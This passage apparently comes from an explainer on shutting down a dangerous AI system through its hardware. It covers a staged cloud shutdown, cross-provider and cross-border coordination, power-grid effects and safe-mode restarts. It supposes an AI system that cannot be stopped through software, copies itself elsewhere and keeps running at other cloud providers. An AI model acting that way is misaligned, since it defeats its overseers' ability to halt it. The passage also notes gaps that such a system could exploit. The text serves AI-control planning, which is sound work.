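If nobody can stop an AI system through its software, officials can go after the computers it runs on. Gruetzemacher's Class 1 measures include shutting down particular groups of machines or whole cloud regions. The gentlest way would be to begin with the narrowest stop and widen it only if that fails:

1. The cloud provider ends the suspect programs and cancels their passwords.
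2. It cuts the affected machines off from the network, so that the system can't send instructions or copy itself elsewhere.
3. It switches off those machines, after saving evidence if there is time.
4. It shuts down the whole data centre.

The last step would also disrupt service for everyone else who rents computers in the building. Amazon's accidental outage in Virginia gives some idea of the damage, even though customers' existing virtual machines kept running in that case.

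Stopping an AI system at only one cloud company could fail, as the New York Stock Exchange's slowdown did in 2010, because a system with accounts at three companies could continue running at the other two. Cloud companies would need to agree to halt the system together, as US exchanges do with trading, and would need a shared way to identify it and contacts who answer at night. Their data centres are also in many countries, so an American order might not be enough. Gruetzemacher suggests that governments negotiate procedures for cross-border shutdowns in advance, which would be hard because several of them already distrust the US government's control over AI.

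Shutdown plans need to include electricity companies too. If five data centres that each use 400 megawatts stop in the same second, the grid has 2,000 megawatts more than it needs, and its frequency and voltage rise. Unless the danger is extreme, data centre operators should shut large sites down one after another, at a pace agreed with the grid operator.

Gruetzemacher suggests that data centres could restart in a "safe mode", in which staff run checks before normal work resumes. Operators could practise this on one group of machines at a time, and bring customers back in batches so that a backlog like Amazon's doesn't overwhelm the system again.
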